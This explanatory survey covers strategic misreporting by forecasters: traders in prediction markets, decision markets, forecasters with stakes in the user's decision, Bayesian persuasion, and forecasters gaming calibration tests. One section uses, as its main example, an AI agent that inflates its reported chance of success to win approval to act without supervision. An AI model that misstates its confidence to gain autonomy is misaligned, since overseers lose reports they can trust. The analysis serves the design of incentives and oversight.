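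Chen and Waggoner (2017) turn this contrast into a general theory in *Informational Substitutes*. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each becomes less valuable once the other is known, and complements if each becomes more valuable. For someone predicting rain, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are probably substitutes, while temperature and dew point tend to be complements because rain depends on how close they are. The full definitions also cover partial and noisy disclosures, since a trader may reveal only some of what it knows.

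Chen and Waggoner prove that, if prices make the signals readable, traders whose signals are strict substitutes rush to reveal everything in every equilibrium, while traders whose signals are strict complements delay as long as possible. If the signals aren't substitutes in this full sense, then for some order of trading there is no equilibrium in which everyone rushes. Whether signals are substitutes depends on the market's score, because that score measures their value, but Chen and Waggoner show that a principal can't always choose a score that makes them substitutes.

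Alice may also bluff, which is worse than waiting. Chen and colleagues consider a market on whether two independent coins both land heads, and restrict Alice's first trade to either telling the truth or acting as if she had seen heads. With fair coins, the starting price is 25%. In equilibrium, Alice tells the truth two thirds of the time and otherwise acts as if she had heads, whatever she saw. When she sets the price at 50%, Bob can't be sure that she has heads, so if he has heads, he raises it only to 75%.

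If Alice actually has tails, the event is impossible. On a logarithmic score in base 2, she first loses 0.585 points by bluffing. Half the time, Bob has heads and raises the price to 75%, and Alice then earns 2 points by cutting it to zero. Her average gain is 0.415 points, the same as she would earn by telling the truth at the start, so she is willing to mix the two strategies. Until her last trade, the price misleads anyone who takes it at face value.

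One remedy is to pay less for later trades. When signals are independent of one another and trading can go on forever, Chen and colleagues find that no equilibrium under the ordinary rule reveals all the traders' information in a finite number of trades. With discounted payments, the price approaches the fully informed probability at an exponential rate in every equilibrium.

Delay matters less if the information comes out before the user has to act. Ostrovsky (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, identifies a class of bets, called separable, for which strategic traders' information always ends up in the price. The class includes any bet that pays out in exactly one state of the world, such as a bet that both coins land heads. For any bet outside the class, the information stays out of the price under some prior beliefs, as it does when the coins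 are fair and the bet is that they land differently. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in what traders know can destroy separability, and study whether letting traders acquire more signals solves the problem.

### Rewards that come when the event does

A forecaster with no rivals and only one report to make may still misreport if the date of its reward depends on the outcome. Suppose the question is whether a volcano will erupt within two years. The principal can score the forecast as soon as the volcano erupts, but if it doesn't erupt, the forecaster has to wait until the end of the second year. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that an impatient forecaster then gains by exaggerating the chance of an eruption.

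Let q be the truthful forecast and e the chance that the event happens early. Suppose the forecaster values an early payment at 1 + r times the same payment made later. It therefore gives extra weight to its score in the early case, where a high forecast does well. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is

$$p = \frac{q + re}{1 + re}$$

For example, suppose the chance of an eruption is 30%, made up of 20% in the first year and 10% in the second. A forecaster who values early payments 25% more does best by reporting 33.3%. If r or e is zero, the formula gives the truthful forecast. The bias is downward instead when only a negative answer can come early, as when a team may be knocked out of a tournament months before anyone could win it.

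When the forecaster reports a whole distribution for the date of the event, Hoga and Lehmann prove that impatience shifts the distribution towards earlier dates. In the limit of extreme impatience, the forecaster puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

They tested the prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting platform that awards reputation points based on the logarithmic score soon after each question is settled. They compared 775 questions with a scheduled answer date, such as an election result, with 798 questions that could be settled early only if the event happened, such as whether a president would dissolve parliament before the end of a term. Impatience should inflate forecasts only in the second group.

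The forecasts fit this pattern. Among events given a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled events happened, compared with 17.1% of those that could happen early. Hoga and Lehmann then compared how each of 202 active forecasters did on the two kinds of event, weighting the forecasts to balance the topics. For events that happen 30% of the time, the fitted average forecast was 32.9% if the date was scheduled and 36.4% if the event could come early. For events that happen 70% of the time, forecasts were about right for scheduled events but averaged 79% for events that could come early. They estimate that removing this extra bias would have improved accuracy on events that could come early by more than 3.5%.

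It is less certain that impatience is the cause. People might instead overestimate how soon dramatic things will happen, which would produce a similar pattern. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low, as their theory predicts, on a limited set of questions asking whether something would not happen. But someone who overestimates the chance of an event should also underestimate the chance that it won't happen, so this evidence doesn't clearly separate the two explanations.

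The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The formula above also holds for the logarithmic score. Under it, even if the event could only happen early, forecasters would have to value early points about 60% more than late ones to raise a forecast from 70% to 79%. Half of the forecasts were made within 118 days of the answer, so this would be remarkable impatience. Hoga and Lehmann nevertheless suspect that the data understate the incentive, because people also like to be honest and may not have noticed that they could gain by exaggerating.

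A principal could offset the bias by increasing the reward over time, but would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. Correcting the forecasts afterwards requires similar knowledge. Removing rewards would remove the incentive to be accurate, and forecasters would still care about their reputations. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to withhold all rewards until then. Rewards then come at the same time whatever the outcome, so impatient forecasters no longer have a reason to favour one answer. However, if the date is distant, the reward may not motivate much effort, and a forecaster who correctly predicts an early disaster will still get public credit as soon as it happens.

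## When the forecaster cares what the user decides

An impatient forecaster exaggerates because the outcome affects when it gets its reward. The user's decision can create a stronger motive to misreport. The decision may determine which predictions anyone can check, and it may directly benefit or harm the forecaster. In either case, a strictly proper score may no longer be enough to make the forecaster truthful.

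### When only the chosen action gets a score

Suppose a user must choose between actions A and B and asks a forecaster for each one's chance of success. The forecaster doesn't care which action the user takes. It knows that A has a 10% chance of success and B a 60% chance. The user will take whichever action has the higher forecast, see whether it works, and score that forecast with the Brier score. Nobody will find out how the other action would have turned out.

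If the forecaster tells the truth, the user takes B, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it says that B has only a 5% chance of success, the user takes A, and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie about B adds nothing to the loss, because the user never tries B. So even a forecaster with no stake in the outcome may steer the user towards an option that is almost certain to fail, because its result is easy to predict.

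Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal treatment of this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They considered a user who always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. They proved that no symmetric score, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, makes the forecaster truthful even about the action this user takes. A truthful forecaster's expected score is a convex function G of the chance of success, and symmetry makes G equal at 10% and 90%. If G is strictly convex, it is lower at 60%, which lies between them, so the forecaster prefers the user to take an action with a 10% chance of success over one with a 60% chance.

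An asymmetric score can solve the problem for a single forecaster. If G(q) = q², the forecaster receives 2p − p² when the chosen action succeeds and loses p² when it fails, where p is its forecast for that action. A truthful forecaster now expects a score of 0.36 if the user takes B and 0.01 if the user takes A. It therefore wants the user to take B, and it does best by stating B's chance correctly. It can still report any chance below 60% for A, so the user makes the right choice but learns little about A.

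A user who only wants the right choice can ask for a recommendation instead of probabilities. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that the user can ensure the forecaster profits most from an honest recommendation exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities represents the user's preferences. This condition holds for any user who maximises expected gain. Such a user can give the forecaster a share of the gain.

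These solutions fail in a decision market, which runs a market scoring rule for each action. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is one third. If the trader reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction. The trader gains by lying under any strictly proper score, because the correction is rewarded only if the company wrongly chooses solar.

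### Giving every action a chance

A decision market can make forecasters strictly truthful about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove this by considering two forecasters who disagree only about an action that the user will certainly not take. Any given report earns both forecasters the same expected score, so no scoring rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but only for a negligible set of forecasts.

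Once every action has a chance, the user can restore truthfulness by dividing the score by the probability of the action it took. Let R(a) be the probability that the user takes action a, and L(a) the expected Brier loss of the forecast for a. The forecaster's total expected loss is then

$$\sum_a R(a)\cdot\frac{L(a)}{R(a)} = \sum_a L(a)$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't lower its expected loss by changing the decision. Suppose the user takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10%. A truthful forecaster expects a loss of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. Forecasting 5% for B would add 0.55², or about 0.30, to that loss, however rarely the user then tried B. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be graded and the less likely ones count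 for more.

The drawback is that the user must sometimes take an action it believes to be worse. In the example, the user's chance of success falls from 60% to 55%. It could try the worse action only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply that action's score by 100. If A succeeded after a forecast of 10%, the forecaster would lose 81 points, a loss few forecasters could bear if points were worth much. Choosing at random may also be unacceptable, for example when the actions are medical treatments. The user needn't fix the probabilities in advance, as long as the forecasters know that every action will have a chance of being chosen and that the user will weight the scores accordingly.

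With two forecasters, the user may not need to randomise. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes that the forecasters' scores add up to zero, so that each gains only by beating the other, and that the user believe the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters know the true chances but say 5% for B. The user takes A, and the forecasters tie. If one switches to the truth, the user takes B, and the truthful forecaster beats its rival by about 0.30. Steering the user towards a predictable action no longer helps, because the rival can predict that action just as easily. Another fix, listed in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), is to score the forecaster on a proxy outcome or on one that the user observes before deciding.

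### Offsetting a stake the user knows

The user in the rain example can score every forecast, because putting up a marquee doesn't affect whether it rains. But suppose the forecaster also rents out marquees and earns b whenever the user puts one up. The user does so whenever the forecaster reports at least a 60% chance of rain, and pays the forecaster a fixed amount minus k times the squared error of the forecast.

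On a 20% day, saying 60% gains the forecaster b but lowers its expected score by k × 0.4² = 0.16k. Telling the truth is therefore best for the forecaster only if k is at least 6.25b. If the forecaster earns $10 from each rental, k must be at least $62.50. On an 80% day, the truthful report already leads to a rental, so the forecaster has no reason to misreport.

If the forecaster's belief can take other values, a larger k helps but never removes the problem. A forecaster whose truthful forecast q is below 60% gains by saying 60% whenever

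$$k(0.6-q)^2 < b, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > 0.6-\sqrt{b/k}$$

When the chance of rain is 59%, the penalty for lying is only 0.0001k, so k must be at least 10,000b for the forecaster to report truthfully. This minimum grows without limit as the chance approaches 60%. The user's loss from the lie shrinks, though, because the user is almost indifferent about putting up the marquee when the chance of rain is close to 60%. Putting it up on a 59% day loses only 0.05 in expectation.

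A user who knows the forecaster's stake in each decision can cancel it by deducting it from the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and a weather forecaster who gets a kickback from the hall. If the mayor pays by a proper score and subtracts the kickback whenever the forecast leads to the hall, the forecaster's total income, including the kickback, equals the proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes such a forecaster truthful has this form. In the rain example, the user would pay $10 less whenever it put up the marquee. It wouldn't have to reveal its 60% threshold, since it could promise to deduct the forecaster's stake in whichever decision it made.

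A forecaster may refuse these terms. If it expects the user to put up the marquee anyway, it could stay silent and collect its $10 without any deduction. To prevent this, the user has to set the score high enough that a truthful forecaster always expects to receive at least as much in total as its favourite decision would have brought. This is expensive when the two sides want opposite things but costs little or nothing when they mostly agree, so Boutilier advises users to consult forecasters who have similar interests or small stakes.

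The user may also know the stake only roughly. Suppose it lies between $9 and $11, and the user deducts $10. The forecaster may then still gain or lose up to $1 if the user acts. With k at $100, a forecaster with an $11 stake will report 60% when it believes anything between 50% and 60%. One with a $9 stake now prefers the user not to act, so it will report just under 60% when it believes anything from 60% to 70%. Boutilier derives general limits on how far such a forecaster's report will stray from its belief and how much the user can lose.

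These limits tighten if the payment penalizes errors most heavily near the user's threshold, since a lie that doesn't change the decision does no harm. For example, the user could pay $66.67 if it rains after a report of at least 60%, $100 if it stays dry after a lower report, and nothing otherwise. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 60%, either report earns $40 on average. Each point between its belief and 60% adds about $1.67 to its expected loss from reporting on the wrong side. A leftover incentive of $1 therefore affects only beliefs within 0.6 points of the threshold, compared with 10 points under the quadratic rule. Like the other V-shaped rules, this one gives the forecaster no reason to reveal more than which side of 60% its belief is on.

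### When the stake is private

A user often has no good way to learn what the forecaster stands to gain. Bo Cowgill proves in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* that, without that knowledge, the user can't make truthful reporting best for every forecaster and also use the reports to decide whether to act. Its chance of acting must be the same after every report. The proof assumes that the forecaster's belief can lie anywhere in some interval, that at least two different stakes are possible at every belief, and that the user asks only for the belief. The result holds however the user's payments depend on the report and the outcome.

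A forecaster with a $10 stake in the user's decision will be truthful on both sides of a 60% threshold only if crossing it costs the forecaster exactly $10 in payments. If the stake is $11, crossing must cost exactly $11. The payments depend only on the report, so the same payments can't make both forecasters truthful.

The full proof also covers a user who responds gradually. Let x(p) be the chance that the user acts after a report of p, and let m₁(p) and m₀(p) be the payments to the forecaster if it rains and if it doesn't. A truthful forecaster with stake θ and belief p expects

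$$U_\theta(p) = \theta\,x(p) + p\,m_1(p) + (1-p)\,m_0(p)$$

1. As with any proper score, U is convex, because it is the highest of the straight lines that give the expected payoff from each fixed report. The line for a report r has slope m₁(r) − m₀(r), so wherever U has a slope at p, that slope is m₁(p) − m₀(p).
2. This slope doesn't depend on θ. So if θ_H and θ_L are the two possible stakes, the curves for them have the same slope almost everywhere. Convex curves have no jumps inside the interval, so the gap between these two must be constant.
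3. The payments cancel when we subtract one curve from the other, leaving a gap of (θ_H − θ_L)x(p). Since the gap is constant, x(p) must be constant too.

The result holds however close the two stakes are, but it requires the possible beliefs to fill an interval. If the only possible beliefs are 20% and 80%, and the forecaster can only gain from the marquee, setting k at 6.25 times the largest possible stake makes every forecaster truthful, and the user can act on the reports. The theorem also covers only exact truthfulness. With a large Brier payment, a user can still learn a lot from the reports and act on them if it accepts that some forecasters near the threshold will lie.

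### Asking about the stake as well

The user can also ask the forecaster how much the decision is worth to the forecaster. Cowgill uses the example of a firm deciding whether to expand a factory. If the firm expands, it gains 1 when demand is high and loses 1 when demand is low. The forecaster is a division manager who knows the chance p that demand will be high and gets a private benefit θ from running a bigger division. This benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the value of p.

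The firm's best option is to let the manager have the expansion on the condition that they pay the firm 1 if demand turns out to be low. The manager expects to gain θ − (1 − p), so they accept exactly when θ + p is at least 1. The more optimistic the manager is, the smaller the private benefit they need to accept, so the decision responds to what they know about demand. The firm doesn't need to find out what demand would have been if it hadn't expanded, because no payment depends on it.

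The decision now depends on the manager's private benefit as well as on demand. A manager with p = 0.8 and θ = 0.1 turns the deal down, although the firm would have gained an average of 0.6 by expanding. A manager with p = 0.2 and θ = 0.9 accepts, and the firm loses an average of 0.6 on the expansion but collects an average of 0.8 in fees. If all values of p are equally likely, the firm earns 1/3 on average. It would earn only 1/4 if it knew p and charged no fee.

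The deal also leaves most of the manager's information hidden, since the firm learns only whether θ + p is at least 1. To learn the probability itself, the firm could ask for it separately and pay the manager a small amount based on the report's Brier score. The manager would have no reason to distort this second report, as long as the firm had committed not to use it in the decision.

Other decision rules can cost the firm more. Suppose it wants to expand whenever the combined gain to both sides, 2p − 1 + θ, is positive. It can get a manager to follow this rule by paying them 1 if demand is high and charging them 1 if demand is low. But this passes the firm's whole gain or loss on to the manager, so the firm earns nothing.

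Cowgill uses "implementation rent" for the least that the principal must pay in such cases to stop people from misreporting their beliefs, on top of the usual cost of getting them to reveal their stakes. Let c(p) be the smallest stake at which the principal acts when the belief is p, and let R(p) be the expected payoff of a forecaster with that belief and the lowest possible stake. Cowgill proves that the principal can carry out the rule, without making anyone worse off for taking part, exactly when R is never negative and both R and R − c are convex. The rent is the smallest possible average of R under these conditions.

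If the graph of c is a straight line or bends only downwards, R can be zero everywhere and there is no rent. This is the case for the deal with the low-demand fee, where c(p) = 1 − p. If the graph bends only upwards, the rent is the average of c(p) minus the value of c at the average belief. For the combined-gain rule, c falls from 1 to 0 as p rises to 50% and then stays at 0. With all values of p equally likely, c averages 0.25 and is 0 at the average belief of 50%, so the rent is 0.25. This is the full amount that the firm would otherwise have earned from the rule, so the firm is left with nothing.

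A principal may therefore do better with a rule that fits its interests slightly less well but costs less to carry out. In a version of the factory example where more optimistic managers tend to have larger private benefits, straightening the cutoff raises the firm's payoff by about 7.1%. All these contracts assume that the manager can pay when demand is low. If managers can't afford the full payment, the rent could increase or a different rule could be best.

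### Raising the bar

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a user who can't change the score or charge the forecaster for a favourable decision, and can choose only how the decision depends on the report. Their main example is an AI agent that reports how likely it is to succeed at a task and may act without supervision if the user approves. The agent's training or some outside standard has already fixed the score, and the agent values approval for its own sake. Unlike Cowgill, they assume that the user knows how much the agent values approval.

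Such a user can make perfect decisions by requiring a higher number than it needs. Suppose k is $100 and the forecaster earns $9 whenever the marquee goes up. The user should then act only on reports of at least 90%. A forecaster who believes 60% would lose $100 × 0.3² = $9 in expected score by saying 90%, which equals what the rental earns. A forecaster who believes less than 60% would lose more than $9 by saying 90%, and so tells the truth. One who believes between 60% and 90% says 90%, and one who believes more than 90% tells the truth. The user therefore acts exactly when the real chance is at least 60%.

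The right bar is the report at which a forecaster who believes 60% would lose exactly b in expected score. Under the Brier score, this is 0.6 + √(b/k). If b is 0.04 times the weight on the score, the bar is 80% under the Brier score but about 73% under the logarithmic score. The user needs no statistics about the weather to set the bar, because it doesn't depend on how often each belief occurs.

The user's decisions are perfect, but the forecaster's reports are not truthful. In the original example, the forecaster reports 90% on every 80% day, so its record is miscalibrated. If many beliefs are possible, it also withholds information by giving the same report whether its belief is 65% or 85%. This doesn't harm the user with the marquee, but it would mislead another user who should act only above 85%. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their setting, any rule that sorts the cases perfectly makes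 some forecasters misreport. Deducting the stake, as Boutilier proposes, would make the reports truthful but wouldn't improve the decisions of the user with the marquee.

The user's probability of acting doesn't have to jump at the bar. It could be zero for reports below 75%, rise in a straight line between 75% and 90%, and stay at 100% from there. This rule also sorts every case correctly. Under the Brier score, a continuous rule can do so only if its steepest part is at least this steep. A slightly shallower rule does little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness. A rule with no corners can't sort perfectly, but it can come as close as the user likes. An earlier abstract by Lovén and Tarkoma stated a minimum loss for smooth rules under scores other than Brier, but the current version shows that no such minimum exists.

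If the stake is more than 0.16k, no bar is high enough to keep out everyone below 60%, because a forecaster who believes slightly less than 60% would still gain by saying 100%. The user can then reduce the expected gain from exaggerating by acting on only some of the 100% reports. With k at $100 and a stake of $32, acting on half of them keeps out everyone below 60%, but the user misses half of the occasions when it should have acted.

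The method also requires the user to know the forecaster's stake. A $4 stake calls for a bar of 80% and a $9 stake for a bar of 90%. If the user sets the bar at 90% and the stake is really $4, the forecaster will raise its report to the bar only when it believes at least 70%, so the user fails to act on days when the forecaster believes between 60% and 70%. If the user sets the bar at 80% and the stake is really $9, the forecaster will raise its report to the bar when it believes at least 50%, so the user wrongly acts on days between 50% and 60%. The decision still responds to the report, which is consistent with Cowgill's theorem because these forecasters aren't reporting truthfully.

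Even a raised bar works only because the forecaster loses something by making a false report. If the user can't reward accuracy, something else has to deter false reports, such as a calibration test or the forecaster's concern for its reputation.

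## What a forecaster with a stake can hide while passing a calibration test

Many users can neither pay for accuracy nor charge for a favourable decision. An investor who reads a bank's free forecasts, for example, can only keep a record of them and stop using them if the record is bad. Jain and Perchet work out how much a forecaster with a stake in the decision can gain from such a user.

In their game, the user checks the whole record before each new forecast. The forecaster passes if its calibration error, measured much like the ECE, is within a margin that depends on the length of the record. The user then takes the next forecast at face value and chooses the best action for that probability. If the forecaster fails, the user ignores it, and it loses an amount c each period, until its record is good enough again.

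The margin must shrink towards zero, or the forecaster could stay miscalibrated for ever. But it mustn't shrink too fast, because a truthful forecaster can fail by chance. Over 100 days in the rain example, chance alone gives a truthful forecaster an ECE of about 0.045 on average. Jain and Perchet prove that if the weather's long-run statistics are stable, there is a schedule of margins under which a truthful forecaster fails only a finite number of times.

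### Mixing dry days with wet ones

Suppose the rain forecaster rents out marquees and earns 1 whenever the user puts one up. If it tells the truth, the user puts one up on the 80% days, which are half of all days. The forecaster does better by saying 60% on every 80% day and on half of the 20% days, and 20% on the remaining days.

These reports are calibrated. The forecaster says 60% on 75% of all days: 50% with an 80% chance of rain and 25% with a 20% chance. It rains on (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) / 0.75 = 60% of the days with this forecast. The user puts up the marquee on each of them, gaining 2 when it rains and losing 3 when it is dry, for an average gain of zero.

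| | Truthful reports | Pooled reports |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the user acts | 50% | 75% |
| Rain on those days | 80% | 60% |
| User's average daily gain | 0.5 | 0 |
| ECE over a long record | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Brier loss | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The Brier loss is higher, but a user who doesn't know what the forecaster knows can't tell that 0.16 was possible.

No calibrated forecaster can get the marquee up on more than 75% of days. An 80% day is 20 points above the user's threshold and a 20% day is 40 points below it, so it takes two 80% days to make up for one 20% day. If the user refuses to act when indifferent, the forecaster can say 61% instead of 60% and still get the marquee up on 73% of days. A forecaster that wanted the marquee to stay in storage could simply say 50% every day, and the user would never act.

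A better-informed forecaster can hide more. If it knew each day's weather for certain, it could forecast 60% on every wet day and on two thirds of the dry days. The user would then act on 83% of days and still gain nothing, although truthful forecasts would now be worth 1 a day.

The user could defend itself by requiring a higher reported probability than it needs before acting, as in the remedy that Lovén and Tarkoma study. If it set the bar at 70%, the forecaster could get the marquee up on 60% of days, and the user would gain 0.3 a day. With a bar of 80%, the forecaster could do no better than identify the 80% days correctly, and the user would gain the full 0.5. But no calibrated report would reach a bar of 81%. To set the bar, the user would need to know the highest probability the forecaster can honestly report, and the user in Jain and Perchet's game doesn't know this.

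### The prosecutor and the judge

The 75% figure is the solution to a standard problem in economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the problem with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. An investigation that always finds the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases.

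The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, and so puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of these 60 people and convicts them all.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems by graphing the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The receiver's possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior, here 30%, and the sender can bring about any set of beliefs that does. The sender's expected payoff can therefore be any average of points on the graph whose beliefs average to the prior. The highest such average is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a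 belief of 0% to 1 at a belief of 50%. Its height at 30% is 0.6, which is the prosecutor's best expected payoff.

The rain forecaster's line starts at 20% because it never has grounds for a lower forecast. It reaches 1 at 60%, so its height at the base rate is

$$\frac{50-20}{60-20} = 0.75$$

The shape of the graph also determines how much the sender reveals. The sender does best by revealing nothing if the payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, and by revealing everything if it is convex. A proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a convex payoff, so the earlier argument for full disclosure is a special case of this result.

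The prosecutor commits to an investigation and can't distort or conceal what it finds, an advantage that forecasters usually lack. A prosecutor who could choose what to say after seeing the evidence would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would stop listening. The rain forecaster does choose what to say after seeing the evidence each morning, so only the calibration test deters it from saying 60% when the chance of rain is 20%.

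### How a calibration test replaces commitment

Jain and Perchet prove that this deterrent is enough. If the process is stable and the penalty is large enough, an informed forecaster's best long-run payoff equals its payoff in the persuasion problem, where it could commit. The user doesn't need to know anything about the weather or the forecaster's strategy.

The proof first shows that the forecaster can't do better. Take any report f that it uses regularly. Let r be the frequency of rain on the days with that report, and q the average truthful forecast on those days. In the long run,

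$$f = r = q$$

The first equality holds because the forecaster is calibrated. The second holds because the forecaster chooses its report before it sees the weather, so good and bad luck average out under any reporting rule. Each report is therefore the average of the truthful forecasts it replaces, which makes the reports a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful ones. If the forecaster uses infinitely many numbers, Jain and Perchet sort nearby reports into bins, apply the argument to each bin and let the bins become narrower. As long as the forecaster passes the test, the user responds to each report as the receiver in the persuasion problem would, so the forecaster can't earn more than it would in that problem.

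It might still gain by failing on purpose. The forecasts it makes while the user ignores it still count towards its record. It could therefore say 60% on too many dry days while the user trusts it, and repair its record afterwards with forecasts that nobody acts on. Jain and Perchet show that a forecaster who fails in a share d of periods has a long-run average payoff of at most

$$V + (\sqrt{2}\,L + L - c)\,d$$

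Here V is the persuasion payoff and L measures the most that the forecaster can gain or lose from a decision. The first term in the brackets allows for the weather on trusted days being more favourable than the reports imply. The second allows for reports that no longer affect any decision. If c is more than (1 + √2)L, the forecaster never gains by failing deliberately. The marquee forecaster needs much less deterrence, because it earns the same from a rental in any weather. It is enough that a failed period is no better for it than a day without a rental.

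The other half of the proof gives a strategy that earns V. The forecaster takes the best policy from the persuasion problem and applies it every day, without needing to look at its past record. In the rain example, it says 60% on an 80% day, and on a 20% day it tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 20%. Over time, the frequencies settle at their expected values, so the reports are calibrated and the share of failed periods goes to zero.

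Other models give the sender the persuasion payoff without commitment by different means. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender chooses strategically what to disclose, and the receiver takes this into account when interpreting the disclosure.

A forecaster can also have a motive to be vague without favouring any particular action. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer, looking for more information. With suitable weights on reputation and time on site, the calibrated reports that benefit the platform most are 15% and 85%. It says 85% on eight ninths of the 95% days and one ninth of the 5% days, and 15% on the rest.

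### What a forecaster without information can get

A forecaster can pass the test without knowing anything about the weather, since Foster and Vohra showed that an uninformed forecaster can produce calibrated forecasts for any sequence of events. Jain and Perchet ask how much such a forecaster can earn while staying approximately calibrated.

The payoff a forecaster can guarantee itself depends on how the weather behaves. If the weather follows a fixed Markov chain, where each day's chances depend only on the last few days, the forecaster can guarantee roughly what it would get by announcing the base rate every day. If the weather can adapt to the forecasts in the worst possible way for the forecaster, the guarantee falls to roughly the lowest payoff in the persuasion problem.

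In the rain example, both guarantees are zero because the user doesn't act at a 50% chance of rain. The informed forecaster gets its rental on 75% of days, so it benefits greatly from its information, but the user gains nothing from the pooled reports. With a base rate of 70%, an uninformed forecaster could get a rental every day if the process is stable, but on only about 25% of days in the worst case. In that case, the chance of rain could stay just below 60% for three quarters of the time, with rain every day for the rest.

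### Charging for miscalibration

A pass-or-fail test with a severe penalty is an extreme form of accountability. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies a forecaster that instead faces a penalty proportional to its miscalibration, such as damage to its reputation. The penalty is λ times the average distance between the forecaster's claim and how often the event actually happens when it makes that claim. The user knows the base rate and reasons about what the forecaster would do, but can't observe its method.

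If λ is zero, the marquee never goes up. If some report led the user to act, the forecaster would make that report every day, and the user wouldn't act on a report it heard every day. With a positive λ, each 20% day that the forecaster moves from the "20%" group to the "60%" group adds 0.4λ to its penalty. The forecaster has no incentive to do this if the user follows reports of 60% with a probability of at most 0.4λ. The user is willing to follow only some of these reports because it is indifferent at 60%. If λ is 1, it follows 40% of them, and the marquee goes up on 30% of days. Once λ reaches 2.5, the user can follow all of them, and the forecaster gets the full persuasion payoff.

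A heavier penalty may help the forecaster more than the user. When λ is 1⅔, the forecaster can do as well by telling the truth to a user who always believes it as by pooling. When λ is 2.5 or more, pooling is the forecaster's best equilibrium, and the user gains nothing. Guo and Shmaya prove for a broad class of such games that the forecaster's payoff in its best equilibrium never falls as λ rises. They interpret λ as a measure of the forecaster's power to commit.

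With more than two possible outcomes, a low penalty also changes what the forecaster says. In one example, a product is worth 1 to the customer with probability 3/8, −1 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/8. When λ is at least 2, the platform recommends all the good products and as many of the −1 products as it can without deterring the customer, or three quarters of all products. When λ is at most 1.25, it recommends all the good products, all the worst ones and a quarter of the −1 products. The recommended and rejected groups then differ more from each other, so the penalty for moving a rejected product into the recommended group is 0.8λ instead of 0.5λ. The larger penalty makes the recommendation more believable, even though it now covers the worst products.

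The result also depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the misstatement. If the penalty for tiny misstatements is almost zero, the forecaster exaggerates in equilibrium. Guo and Shmaya give an example with a base rate of 25% and a customer who needs at least a 50% chance to buy. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is smooth. With λ equal to 1, the platform claims about 82% when the true chance is 50%. The customer infers the true chance from the claim and buys because 50% is enough.

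Guo and Shmaya looked for such exaggeration on the property website Redfin, which labelled a house a "hot home" if it estimated at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, only 53.1% had an accepted offer in time. The labels were clearly miscalibrated in that market, but an honest algorithm that suited the market badly could have produced the same figure.

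Even when the penalty for lying is high, there is an equilibrium in which the forecaster always announces the base rate and the user ignores any other claim. Guo and Shmaya find this implausible, because a user who unexpectedly hears a bold claim should conclude from the high penalty that it is close to the truth. They show that when even small misstatements carry a proportionate penalty, this reasoning leaves only the strategies the forecaster would choose if it could commit to one in advance.

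### Allowing some miscalibration

Any practical test has to tolerate some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, give the forecaster an ECE budget and assume that the user trusts every forecast as long as the forecaster stays within it. In the rain example, each 0.01 of budget lets the forecaster say 60% on another 2.5% of days, and the user loses another 0.05 a day. With a budget of 0.1, the forecaster can say 60% every day, and the user loses 0.5 a day by believing it.

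Feng and Tang find a general pattern when the forecaster cares only about the user's action. It uses the calibration error the test allows to make its highest forecasts too high and its lowest too low, and keeps those in the middle calibrated. At the optimum, a little more error brings the same gain at either end. They note that neural networks are often overconfident in a similar way, and suggest that the theory explains this if the training loss is treated as the forecaster's payoff. This is doubtful for networks trained on the usual logarithmic loss, which is a proper score and so rewards truthful probabilities.

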